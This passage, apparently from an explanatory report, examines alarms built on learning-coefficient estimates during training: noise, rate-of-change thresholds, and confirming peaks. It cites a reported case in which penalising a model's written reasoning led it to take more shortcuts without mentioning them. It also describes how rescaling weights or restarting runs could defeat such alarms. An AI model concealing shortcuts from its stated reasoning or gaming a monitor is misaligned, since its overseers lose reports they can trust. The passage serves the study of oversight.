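When calculated from the standard deviation of repeated estimates, a shift of this size would be only about 4 points in the regression transformer, whose estimate rose by 149 points in a single stage. The team could instead compare each reading with the normal value for that point in training, but to establish those values it would need many earlier runs with the same architecture, data and sampler settings.

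An alarm based on the estimate's rate of change is unaffected by a constant shift in the estimate, but it is still affected by changes in how much each unit of structure adds. For example, the language model's estimate rose by an average of 29 per thousand steps while the model learned word pairs, 4 while it learned common phrases, and 1.0 while the induction heads formed. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the induction circuit would have been on for most of the first 6,500 steps.

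Detecting a turning point requires the least invariance, but confirming one takes time. The regression transformer's estimate peaked at step 40,000 and fell by 12.3 over the next 86,000 steps. If estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 4.2, the difference between two has a standard deviation of 5.9. A team that waited for a fall of twice that amount, or 11.9, might not have confirmed the peak until about 80,000 steps after it happened, though the estimate kept falling until step 320,000. Averaging four estimates at each checkpoint would halve the required fall but quadruple the computation.

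### When training changes the signal

A signal can also lose its meaning because developers train against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who judged the run by the model's stated reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In factor-model terms, the penalty had weakened the relation between the score and the construct. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

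An alarm based on the LLC estimate could fail in the same way. In the small network that outputs uvx, rescaling the two weights can lower the estimate from 0.48 to 0.15 without changing the network's function or its true LLC. Penalizing the estimate could therefore reward rescaling without removing the mechanism that had raised the estimate.

Developers could weaken an alarm even without such a penalty by restarting training whenever it goes off. If the danger comes from the training data, every new run may be dangerous too. If every run is dangerous and the alarm has an independent 80 percent chance of detecting each one, the first undetected run would come on the fifth attempt on average.
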